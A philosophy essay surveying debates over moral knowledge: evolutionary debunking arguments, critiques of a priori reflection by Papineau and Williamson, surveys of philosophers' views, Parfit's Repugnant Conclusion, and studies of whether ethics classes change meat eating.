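If moral properties are real but not natural, they probably don't cause anything, so it is hard to see how we could find out about them. Paul Benacerraf raised a similar problem about mathematics in 1973. Numbers have no effects, and he assumed that knowing something requires some causal connection with it. Most philosophers have since given up that assumption. You can know that the sun will rise tomorrow, though tomorrow's sunrise has no effects today.

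Hartry Field restated the problem of mathematical knowledge without assuming a causal theory of knowledge. If mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are nearly always true, we should expect an explanation for this remarkable match between the beliefs and the facts. If no explanation is possible even in principle, we have a reason to doubt that the match exists. Our belief that the sun will rise tomorrow matches the facts because the earth's rotation causes both the sunrise and, through our past experience, the belief. The question for ethics is what could similarly explain a match between our moral beliefs and the moral facts.

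If moral principles are true by definition, understanding them could explain why we get them right. A Cornell realist can say that people's needs cause our beliefs about what they need. Non-naturalists who think moral principles are synthetic have the most to explain. Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say that we grasp the nature of certain acts, but they still need to explain how we do this.

A non-naturalist can point out that mathematics has the same problem and that nobody should give up arithmetic because of it. This is a fair reply, but Harman thought that science needs mathematics and doesn't need moral principles. Mathematicians also agree far more than moral philosophers do, so it is clearer in their case that there is a success to explain.

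A defender of moral intuitions can also say that basic moral truths are necessary. They couldn't have been false, so we don't need to explain how our beliefs would have changed if the truth had been different. It may be enough that we couldn't easily have believed something else, though perhaps we could have. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin suggested that if people lived like hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

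### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street developed this thought into an argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Her target is realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had a huge influence on what human beings value.
2. Either this influence has some relation to the independent truths about value, or it has none.
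3. If it has none, our beliefs about value are probably mostly wrong, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it has one, the realist must say that selection favoured ancestors who recognised these truths.
5. But biology has a better explanation. Valuing their children and returning favours led our ancestors to act in ways that helped them leave descendants, whether or not it was true that these things were good.
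6. So realists must accept either that we know almost nothing about value or a bad scientific theory.

Street thinks we should give up realism rather than conclude that nobody has moral knowledge. In her view, what is valuable ultimately depends on what we value. A Kantian who derives morality from the nature of agency could also accept much of her argument.

Selection has clearly influenced what we value, but realists can doubt that its influence is as great as step 1 requires. We can use our evolved brains to do physics, which was of no use to our ancestors, and we can also use them to reflect on the values we inherited. Street answers that when we reflect on one value we rely on others, which selection has influenced too. This is true of much moral reflection, but the two sides disagree partly about whether it is true of all of it. Someone who thinks Sidgwick's axioms are evident to reason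 alone will say that it isn't.

Street compares the possibility in step 3 to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine your course. You would be very unlikely to arrive, but we can say this because we know where Bermuda is and how much ocean surrounds it. Katia Vavova argues that debunkers face a dilemma. If we may not rely on any moral beliefs, we have no idea what is morally true, and so no reason to think that evolution led us away from it. If we may rely on some, we can compare them with the beliefs evolution would have given us, and the two seem to match fairly well. For example, we think that pain is bad and that parents should look after their children, and selection would have favored both beliefs.

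This weakens step 3, but it may not satisfy someone who shares Field's worry that, if our beliefs are mostly true, nobody has explained why. A person can have that worry without claiming that our beliefs are probably false.

### Third factors

David Enoch offers such an explanation. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, our ancestors' moral beliefs were often true even though no moral fact caused them, because selection led them to believe that whatever helped them survive was good. The beliefs match the facts because both are connected with survival. Knut Skarsaune gives a similar explanation but assumes instead that pleasure is usually good. Erik Wielenberg assumes that any creature with certain mental abilities has rights. A creature needs those same abilities to believe that it has rights, so any creature that believes this is correct.

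Each of these explanations starts with a moral assumption, which critics consider circular. Realists can reply that we also rely on our eyes when we explain why eyes are reliable, since biologists had to look at them. But the study of eyesight could have shown that our eyes are unreliable, and it did reveal that each eye has a blind spot. It is harder to see how a third-factor explanation could show the person who gives it that their moral beliefs are unreliable. Imagine a man who believes that only his own tribe's survival matters. He can say that selection favoured this belief because it helped the tribe survive, that the tribe's survival is good, and that his belief is therefore no accident, and this explanation is no worse than Enoch's.

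Third-factor explanations can show that a realist's beliefs fit together and that she needn't regard their truth as a coincidence, but they can't persuade anyone who doubts the assumption they start from. Enoch himself allows that it may still be a small piece of luck that survival is good.

They also give little support to the claim about wellbeing. Survival isn't wellbeing, and selection could spread a tendency to worry if worriers lived longer and had more children. Selection would also have favoured concern for relatives and people who reciprocate much more than concern for distant strangers. Even if Enoch explains how we could know that our own survival is good, we need another explanation for the belief that everyone has some reason to promote anyone's wellbeing.

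### Whether benevolence escapes

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that natural selection can't easily explain Sidgwick's principle that I ought to care about anyone else's good as much as my own. Ancestors who treated strangers like their own children would have left fewer descendants. Yet people accept the principle, and thinkers in several traditions seem to have reached something like it independently. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that reason probably led them to it. In their view, natural selection gave us the ability to reason because it was generally useful, and that ability lets us discover moral truths as it lets us discover truths of higher mathematics. They think selection would encourage egoism, by contrast. If they are right, they have removed the contradiction Sidgwick found between egoism and the principle of equal concern for others.

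But natural selection fits egoism less well than it might seem. Selection favours parents who risk their lives for their children, and an egoist who didn't care about his children would think such parents foolish. A belief that selection didn't favour may also have other causes unrelated to its truth. Our ancestors lived in small groups, where general sympathy mostly benefited relatives and friends, and the same sympathy may now extend to strangers. Religious teaching and trade may have extended it further. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that Sidgwick's principle demands far more than anyone's sympathy does. That is a good reply, but a principle that demands so much is also harder to believe. Many people who think carefully about it accept only the weaker claim that strangers matter somewhat, and sympathy could explain why they accept that.

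Guy Kahane has raised a deeper problem. Under the principle, everyone's good matters equally, but the principle doesn't specify what anyone's good is. To apply it, we need other beliefs, such as the belief that suffering is bad for the person who suffers, and natural selection explains very well why we believe this. If the explanation discredits the belief, we could accept the principle and still not know what to care about. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could say that we know agony is bad because we have felt it, although perhaps we feel only how much we dislike it. Or they could say that a belief can be justified on reflection even when natural selection explains why we have it. But a mother could then say the same about her belief that she has a special reason to save her own child, which the evolutionary argument was supposed to discredit.

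## Whether a priori moral philosophy is unproductive

Even if reflection can justify some moral beliefs, moral philosophers who rely on it might still achieve little. David Papineau thinks that whatever philosophers can know by thought alone is too trivial to interest them. Timothy Williamson thinks that we learn nothing deep about a piece of knowledge by calling it a priori. Other critics complain that philosophers have argued about right and wrong for centuries without settling anything. Someone could accept any one of these complaints and reject the others.

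### Papineau's dilemma

Papineau (2009), in *The poverty of analysis*, argued that philosophers need the same kind of empirical support for their claims as scientists do. He later posed a dilemma for anyone who treats intuitions as a priori evidence. In outline, Papineau (2015), in *The Nature of A Priori Intuitions*, reasons like this:

1. What a philosopher intuits is either analytic or synthetic.
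2. If it is analytic, she may know it a priori, but it is too empty to matter to philosophy.
3. If it is synthetic, it may matter, but in a philosophical debate she can't treat it as something she already knows a priori.
4. So intuitions don't give philosophers a priori knowledge that matters to philosophy.

Step 2 needs an account of why analytic claims are empty. Papineau first said that they don't imply that anything exists. "Any vixen is a female fox" would be true even if there were no vixens. Joachim Horvath, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Experimental Philosophy, Rationalism and Naturalism*, pointed out that the same goes for "any vixen is a vertebrate", which is synthetic. Papineau accepted the correction and now says that replacing an analytic claim's words with their definitions turns it into a truth of logic, so it takes us no further than logic does.

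The principle that people have a pro tanto duty to keep their promises would be analytic if "promise" meant an undertaking that creates such a duty. But then a person who told her friend "I'll look after your dog" couldn't tell whether she had promised anything until she knew whether those words created a duty, and the definition wouldn't help her find out.

Papineau's example of witches is like Boghossian's example of neutrinos. We learn from the definition of a witch only what a witch would be, so people who think there are no witches have no reason to investigate further.

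Papineau also warns that some disputes that look deep are only about words. Perhaps nobody ever decided whether "free will" requires that an action be undetermined, or only that it come from the agent's beliefs and desires. He thinks that instead of asking what the phrase means, we should ask whether any actions that come from beliefs and desires are undetermined and, if none are, whether that should affect how we praise and blame people. This seems sensible, but the question about praise and blame is a moral one, and it is hard to see what further evidence would answer it once we knew how actions come about.

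Papineau sees no contradiction in synthetic a priori knowledge, and thinks we may have some. For example, our belief that objects don't vanish when nobody is looking may come from our genes or upbringing. He counts such knowledge as a priori if the person who has it didn't need her own perceptions to support it, even if her ancestors needed theirs. By this standard, a child whose parents teach her that cruelty is wrong could know it a priori. Horvath objects that this depends on the problematic view that testimony is an a priori source of knowledge.

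But Papineau doesn't think philosophers can rely on this kind of knowledge. In his view, philosophical problems arise when things we take for granted conflict. For example, mirrors seem to reverse left and right but not up and down, although they reflect light the same way in every direction. When we face a problem like this, at least one of our beliefs is false and we don't know which, so he gives our assumptions no weight merely for seeming true. He also thinks philosophers have a poor record, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he lists some of their discredited intuitions, such as that space must be Euclidean and that no purely mechanical being can reason.

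If the principle about promises is synthetic, Papineau would trust neither it nor the tempting thought that only consequences matter, because the two conflict. An intuitionist can reply that the conflict shows that at least one of them is false, not that neither deserves any trust. When an experiment contradicts a prediction, physicists don't give up every assumption they used to make it. They keep the ones they have most reason to believe.

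Papineau can answer that physicists have independent evidence for their assumptions, and ask what evidence anyone has for a moral principle. In his encyclopedia entry, he considers making an exception for morality but doubts that he needs one, because there is nothing to know if there are no moral facts, and if moral facts are natural facts with causes and effects, we should expect to learn about them from experience. Boyd and Railton also hoped that we could learn moral facts from experience, but neither could point to an observation showing that strangers matter.

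Someone who is sure that strangers matter could therefore conclude that the dilemma must contain a mistake. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how reflection gets at the truth. Papineau thinks that believing in a power of rational insight without such an explanation is more like faith than serious theory, and intuitionists do owe him an explanation.

Papineau thinks philosophers should keep using armchair methods, because imagined cases are a good way to uncover assumptions we didn't know we had. Scientists use such cases too. Einstein devised a thought experiment to argue that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Physicists now reject one of its assumptions, but the thought experiment led J. S. Bell to derive an inequality that they could test.

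Most of us think it would be wrong for a doctor to cut up one patient to save five, which shows that we don't believe in always saving the greater number. An intuitionist takes this reaction as evidence that the principle is false, whereas Papineau takes it only as evidence of what we believe. They could use much the same armchair methods and disagree only about what to do with the results.

### Williamson on crimson and *Who's Who*

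Papineau's dilemma matters only if it matters whether knowledge is a priori, and Williamson doubts that it does. He accepts that a priori and empirical knowledge differ, and that people who learn the difference from a few examples classify new ones in the same way. But we can also sort bicycles into red ones and others. Williamson (2024) observes in *Is the A Priori/A Posteriori Distinction Superficial?* that painting a red bicycle green moves it from one group to the other without changing anything important.

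His best-known argument, from 2013, compares two claims:

- All crimson things are red.
- All recent volumes of *Who's Who* are red.

The claim that all crimson things are red seems a priori, and the claim that all recent volumes of *Who's Who*, a British directory of prominent people, are red is plainly empirical. Williamson imagines someone called Norman, who has learned to recognise crimson things, red things and recent volumes of *Who's Who*, but has never considered either claim. When someone asks him whether all crimson things are red, he imagines something crimson, judges that it is red, and concludes that they all are. He reaches the claim about *Who's Who* in the same way, by imagining a recent volume without recalling any particular one.

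Williamson thinks Norman gains knowledge both times, and in almost exactly the same way. Experience gave him the concepts and also trained the skills he uses in imagination, but he doesn't use his past experiences as evidence. If Williamson is right, the usual contrast between experience as a source of concepts and experience as evidence leaves out the important role of experience in training these skills.

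Boghossian (2020), in *Do We Have Reason to Doubt the Importance of the Distinction*, denies that Norman could learn the colour of the books this way. Suppose you remember that all the taxis you saw in London were the same dark colour, but not which colour. You can't find out by imagining a taxi and seeing what colour it is. If Norman knows that the books are red, he is probably recalling a general picture of what they look like, even if he can't recall seeing any particular one.

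Boghossian adds that Norman can't generalise from one imagined book unless he has reason to believe that the volumes have a typical colour and that the one he imagines has it. Only experience could give him that reason. To generalise from one imagined shade of crimson, he needs reason to believe that the shade is typical of crimson, but he can get that reason by reflection. So the two cases differ as the traditional distinction implies.

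Wright (2023), in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, broadly agrees but finds a better example than crimson. Norman imagines a square, turns it 45 degrees so that it stands on a corner, and concludes that all squares are diamonds. Wright then considers real objects. If Norman looks at one volume of *Who's Who*, he clearly can't conclude that all the volumes are red unless he has some reason to think the publishers always use the same colour. But if he turns one paper square, it would be silly to cut out and turn more. Wright sees no reason why this difference should disappear when Norman only imagines the book and the square.

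Boghossian thinks that in both cases, the square and the book, Norman needs a reason to believe that his example is typical. Wright's objection to Williamson doesn't depend on whether Boghossian is right. If Norman needs a reason in the case of the square, he can find it by thought. If he doesn't need one, the case of the square differs from the case of the book in another way.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chudnoff describes another difference that he and Joshua Schechter have both noticed. If Norman learned that all his experiences of *Who's Who* had been hallucinations, he would lose his justification for believing that the books are red. But he could learn that he had only ever hallucinated crimson things and still be justified in believing that crimson things are red.

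Ross's principle about promises seems to pass this test. If you learned that you had hallucinated every promise you remember, you would have to revise your beliefs about what you owe to whom, but you would have no new reason to doubt that people ought to keep promises.

It is hard to know a priori that a moral principle holds in every case, however. Wright thinks one of the hardest questions about a priori knowledge is how anyone can move from a single imagined square to a conclusion about all squares. The move is harder still with promises, because it raises a worry nobody has about squares. You can imagine someone breaking a promise to a friend and judge that this counts against what he did. But to generalize, you also need to know that you haven't left out anything that could make a difference in other cases, such as that the promise was to help with a murder.

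### Checking a proof

Williamson's later argument starts from mathematics, which most people consider the clearest example of a priori knowledge. A mathematician writes down a long proof and checks it line by line the next morning. She recognises by sight, as a chess player recognises a position, that one passage has the form "if A, then C; A; so C". She probably developed this skill by looking at written arguments. If someone then told her that she had been hallucinating half the time, she would no longer know that the proof was correct. She could try to go through it in her head, but she would be using the same skill in her imagination, and long proofs are too much for anyone's memory.

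A defender of the distinction can say that the mathematician's eyesight has to work properly but isn't part of her evidence. Boghossian warns that this reply might make geology a priori too. Geologists believe that an asteroid once struck the earth because certain sediments contain clusters of carbon atoms. If eyesight only gives the mathematician access to her evidence, we might have to say the same about the geologist. Boghossian's solution is that a believer's justification includes her mental states and not just the facts she has access to. So the geologist's visual experience is part of her justification for believing what she does about the sediments.

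We then have to explain why the mathematician's visual experience isn't part of her justification too. One difference is that her theorem isn't about the marks on the page, and any other legible copy would do, whereas the geologist needs to know what is in the rock. This seems to support the distinction, though it doesn't show that the distinction is as important as philosophers have thought.

Williamson thinks our beliefs can depend on both our experience and the way our minds are built, so neither "a priori" nor "empirical" describes the resulting knowledge well. He doesn't claim that all knowledge is empirical, but he doubts that we have a special faculty for knowing necessary truths, because it would have used our ancestors' energy without helping them survive. He thinks we do mathematics and philosophy by putting ordinary abilities to new uses.

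Boghossian holds that we know basic moral principles by intuition and not just by understanding them. Wright objects that it is unclear how such a faculty could work. If nothing in our concept of wrongness determines which acts are wrong, it is unclear what connects us to the property of wrongness. Chemists could investigate what samples of water have in common, but Wright can't see how anyone would look for a hidden nature shared by torture and swindling the elderly.

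If Williamson is right, philosophers should worry less about whether moral knowledge is a priori, but it doesn't follow that moral reflection accomplishes nothing. Critics could no longer dismiss a principle merely because its defenders reached it by armchair reflection, and the defenders could no longer claim special authority for it on those grounds. Papineau's demand for an explanation of why philosophers' intuitions are reliable would remain, whatever we call those intuitions.

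### Empty ideas and practical problems

The complaint about results often extends well beyond ethics. In *Empty Ideas* (2014), Peter Unger argues that analytic philosophers have said almost nothing about concrete reality, apart from some parochial claims about matters such as how people use words. He calls an idea "concretely substantial" if its truth or falsity makes a difference to what the concrete world is like, and "concretely empty" otherwise. He thinks most philosophers since about 1970 have mistakenly believed they were offering substantial ideas. The main exception he allows is David Lewis's theory that there are many concrete worlds besides ours.

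Unger mostly targets metaphysics and the philosophy of mind and language, not ethics, but his critique might be extended to moral principles. If basic moral principles are necessary truths, they hold however the concrete world turns out, so they seem to be concretely empty. Even so, they can guide choice, because we apply them to facts that could have been otherwise.

Unger's own book *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) is an example. He describes a driver who refuses to take a badly injured stranger to hospital because the blood would ruin his expensive leather seats, and someone who throws away a charity's letter asking for money to save children's lives. Most people think only the driver did something seriously wrong. Unger argues that they have no good reason to judge the two so differently, and that well-off people ought to give away much more than they do. If he is right, many of his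 readers ought to live differently, even if he has discovered nothing about concrete reality.

Philip Kitcher complains that philosophers have lost touch with the problems that made philosophy worth doing. In *Philosophy Inside Out* (2011), he compares them to musicians who practise harder and harder finger exercises, admire one another's technique, and wonder why nobody else comes to listen. He offers an alternative for ethics in *The Ethical Project* (2011). He argues that our ancestors lived in small groups and often quarrelled because they ignored one another's wishes. They made rules to remedy these failures of altruism, and people have been revising the rules ever since. On his view, ethics makes progress by solving such problems, much as technology does, rather than by discovering moral facts that already existed. He thinks philosophers have no special authority over the answers, but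 can suggest changes and help people discuss them.

Kitcher's account explains why ethics is worth doing and makes success easier to recognise, but people have to agree on what counts as a problem. Slave owners thought the problem was how to prevent revolts. Kitcher can answer that they were ignoring the wishes of the people they enslaved, and that ethics exists to correct this kind of failure. Even if that was its original purpose, we can ask why we should keep to it, since people often find better uses for old tools. He thinks we should settle such questions in a conversation that takes everyone's needs seriously. This is attractive, but it assumes that everyone's needs matter, which is close to what Sidgwick thought he knew by reflection.

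### What philosophers agree about

If a priori reflection led to moral knowledge, we might expect philosophers to agree more over time. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020, repeating many of the same questions. The main group had 931 respondents the first time and 1,785 the second. In 2009, 71 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a priori knowledge, a figure that Chapman, Ellis and colleagues mention in *In Defense of Intuitions* when describing a revival of rationalism. *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, which analyses the 2009 results, reports that other philosophers had predicted a rate at least 15 per cent lower.

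| Accept or lean towards | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A priori knowledge | 71% | 73% |
| Deontology | 26% | 32% |
| Consequentialism | 24% | 31% |
| Virtue ethics | 18% | 37% |

The figures for the three moral theories aren't strictly comparable across the two years, because respondents could endorse more than one theory in 2020. But no theory had a majority in either year. Someone who believes in a priori knowledge may be thinking only of logic and mathematics, so the survey doesn't show that most philosophers believe in a priori moral knowledge.

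Philosophers agree more about some practical questions. In a 2020 survey, about 82 per cent thought that abortion in the first trimester is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and about 75 per cent thought that capital punishment is impermissible. This agreement may not be due to philosophical argument, since people with similar education and politics often agree without having studied any ethics. Consequentialists and followers of Ross would also agree that suffering counts against an act, but the survey didn't include that question.

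A survey can't measure every kind of result. For example, philosophers who disagree about what to believe may still discover that certain individually attractive beliefs can't all be true.

### Two hundred people

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared populations of different sizes. Suppose we can measure how well a person's life goes, and that any life above zero is worth living. Here are three possible outcomes:

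| Outcome | Who exists | Total wellbeing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at level 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | The same 100 at level 10, and 100 more at level 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
| B | 200 people at level 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

The argument about them goes like this:

1. A+ is not worse than A. The extra people are glad to be alive, and their existence harms nobody.
2. B is better than A+. It has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality.
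3. If A were better than B, A would also be better than A+, since B is better than A+.
4. But A is not better than A+, by step 1. So A is not better than B.

Step 3 relies on the transitivity of "better than", the principle that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Many people will think A is better than B because everyone in A has a better life. But they can't consistently hold this view and accept steps 1 and 2 unless they deny transitivity.

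Repeating the argument until we reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living doesn't show that this population is no worse than A, because "not worse than" isn't transitive. A career in law may be no worse than a career in music, and the career in music no worse than the same legal career with a small bonus, even though law without the bonus is worse than law with it.

To repeat the argument, we need a stronger first step. Suppose that adding the 100 people at level 4 also raises the original 100 from 10 to 10.1. Everyone who would have existed anyway is now better off, and the added people have lives worth living. If this outcome is *better* than A, then B is better than A. In the same way, a population of 400 at level 6 is better than one of 200 at level 8, and so on, until we conclude that a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than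 A. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer accepts it, partly because of an argument like this one.

The arithmetic doesn't settle which belief to give up. One option is to hold that the best population is the one with the highest average, so A is best and adding the people at level 4 made things worse. This view also has an implication that is hard to believe: if ten people are in torment at level −10, adding ten more at −8 is an improvement, because it raises the average to −9.

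Or she could say that a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some critical level, such as 7, and subtract 7 from each person's wellbeing before adding up. Then A scores 300, A+ scores 0 and B scores 200, so A is best again. But adding one person in torment at −10 lowers the total by 17, while adding 100 people at level 4 lowers it by 300. She would have to prefer creating the person in torment to creating 100 people with lives worth living.

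Parfit hoped that someone would find a theory that avoids all such results. In 2011 Gustaf Arrhenius published a proof that no theory can meet five conditions, which are roughly these:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same wellbeing and is better off than anyone in the other, it is the better population.
- There is some number of people such that making one other person slightly better off is never worth reducing that many from very high wellbeing to lives barely worth living.
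- A slight loss to one person is worth accepting if it brings enough worse-off people up to her new level.
- There is some number of people with bad lives such that adding any number of people with lives worth living would be at least as good as adding them.
- There is some group of very happy people such that adding them is at least as good as adding a certain number of people in torment together with any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

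A theory that adds up everyone's wellbeing violates the condition about the very happy group, because the total wellbeing of enough people with lives barely worth living will outweigh that group's wellbeing. Theories that use average wellbeing or a critical level violate the condition about adding people with bad lives.

The proof also assumes that we can get from a very good life to one barely worth living in a limited number of slight steps. Teruji Thomas argued in 2018 that we can't take this for granted. If he is right, we may be able to avoid the proof's conclusion, but only by accepting a controversial view of what makes lives better or worse.

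The theorem is a discovery, since nobody knew it when Parfit began his search, and Arrhenius proved it without making any observations. Papineau could reply that it belongs to logic. He allows that a few theorems of logic may be philosophically significant, but thinks they won't help defenders of intuition much. Indeed, we learn something from the theorem about which populations are better only if we have some reason to believe its conditions.

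If a theorem shows that five conditions can't all be true, we have to be less sure of at least one of them, but we don't have to distrust all our intuitions, as Papineau would say we should. The probabilities of the five conditions can't add up to more than four, so we can't be more than 80 per cent confident of every one. But we can be 95 per cent confident of four of them if we are at most 20 per cent confident of the fifth. We have to decide which to doubt by comparing how plausible they seem.

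In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists published a statement agreeing that leading to the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't by itself show that a theory of population ethics is inadequate, though they didn't agree on which theory to accept.

These results also show that the claim that everyone has some reason to promote anyone's wellbeing is ambiguous. It could mean only that we have a reason to make people's lives go better, or also that we have a reason to create people whose lives would go well. Someone who accepts it in the narrower sense has not yet taken a position on whether A+ is better than A.

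### Ethics classes and meat

Moral philosophy might also produce results by changing what people do, though some evidence suggests that it has little effect on how philosophers behave. In a 2014 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 60 per cent of ethics professors said regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten some at their last evening meal, which wasn't clearly lower than the figure for other professors.

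Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer had more success with students. In an experiment published in 2020, they assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article and joined a 50-minute discussion, and could also watch a short video. In the article on meat, James Rachels starts from the principle that it is wrong to cause suffering without a good enough reason, and argues that factory farming violates it.

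Afterwards, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that studied meat, and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group. Students were also given meal vouchers to see what they would buy, but too few used them for the researchers to detect any effect.

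The same team ran a follow-up with 730 students, who all read and discussed Rachels. Half also watched a video with footage of factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and watching the video made no difference. The researchers had receipts for 113 of these students and for a comparison group of 226 who had not taken part. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share with meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent for participants and didn't change for the comparison group.

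The smaller second study replicated the finding, but without randomly assigning students to be taught or not. The effect is modest, and nobody has shown how long it lasts. It is unclear how much of it came from the argument, since the students heard their classmates' and teaching assistants' opinions too. Rachels's argument also relies on facts about farms that students could not have worked out for themselves. A change in what students buy is no evidence that Rachels is right, because a good teacher could probably have persuaded some of them that eating meat is harmless.
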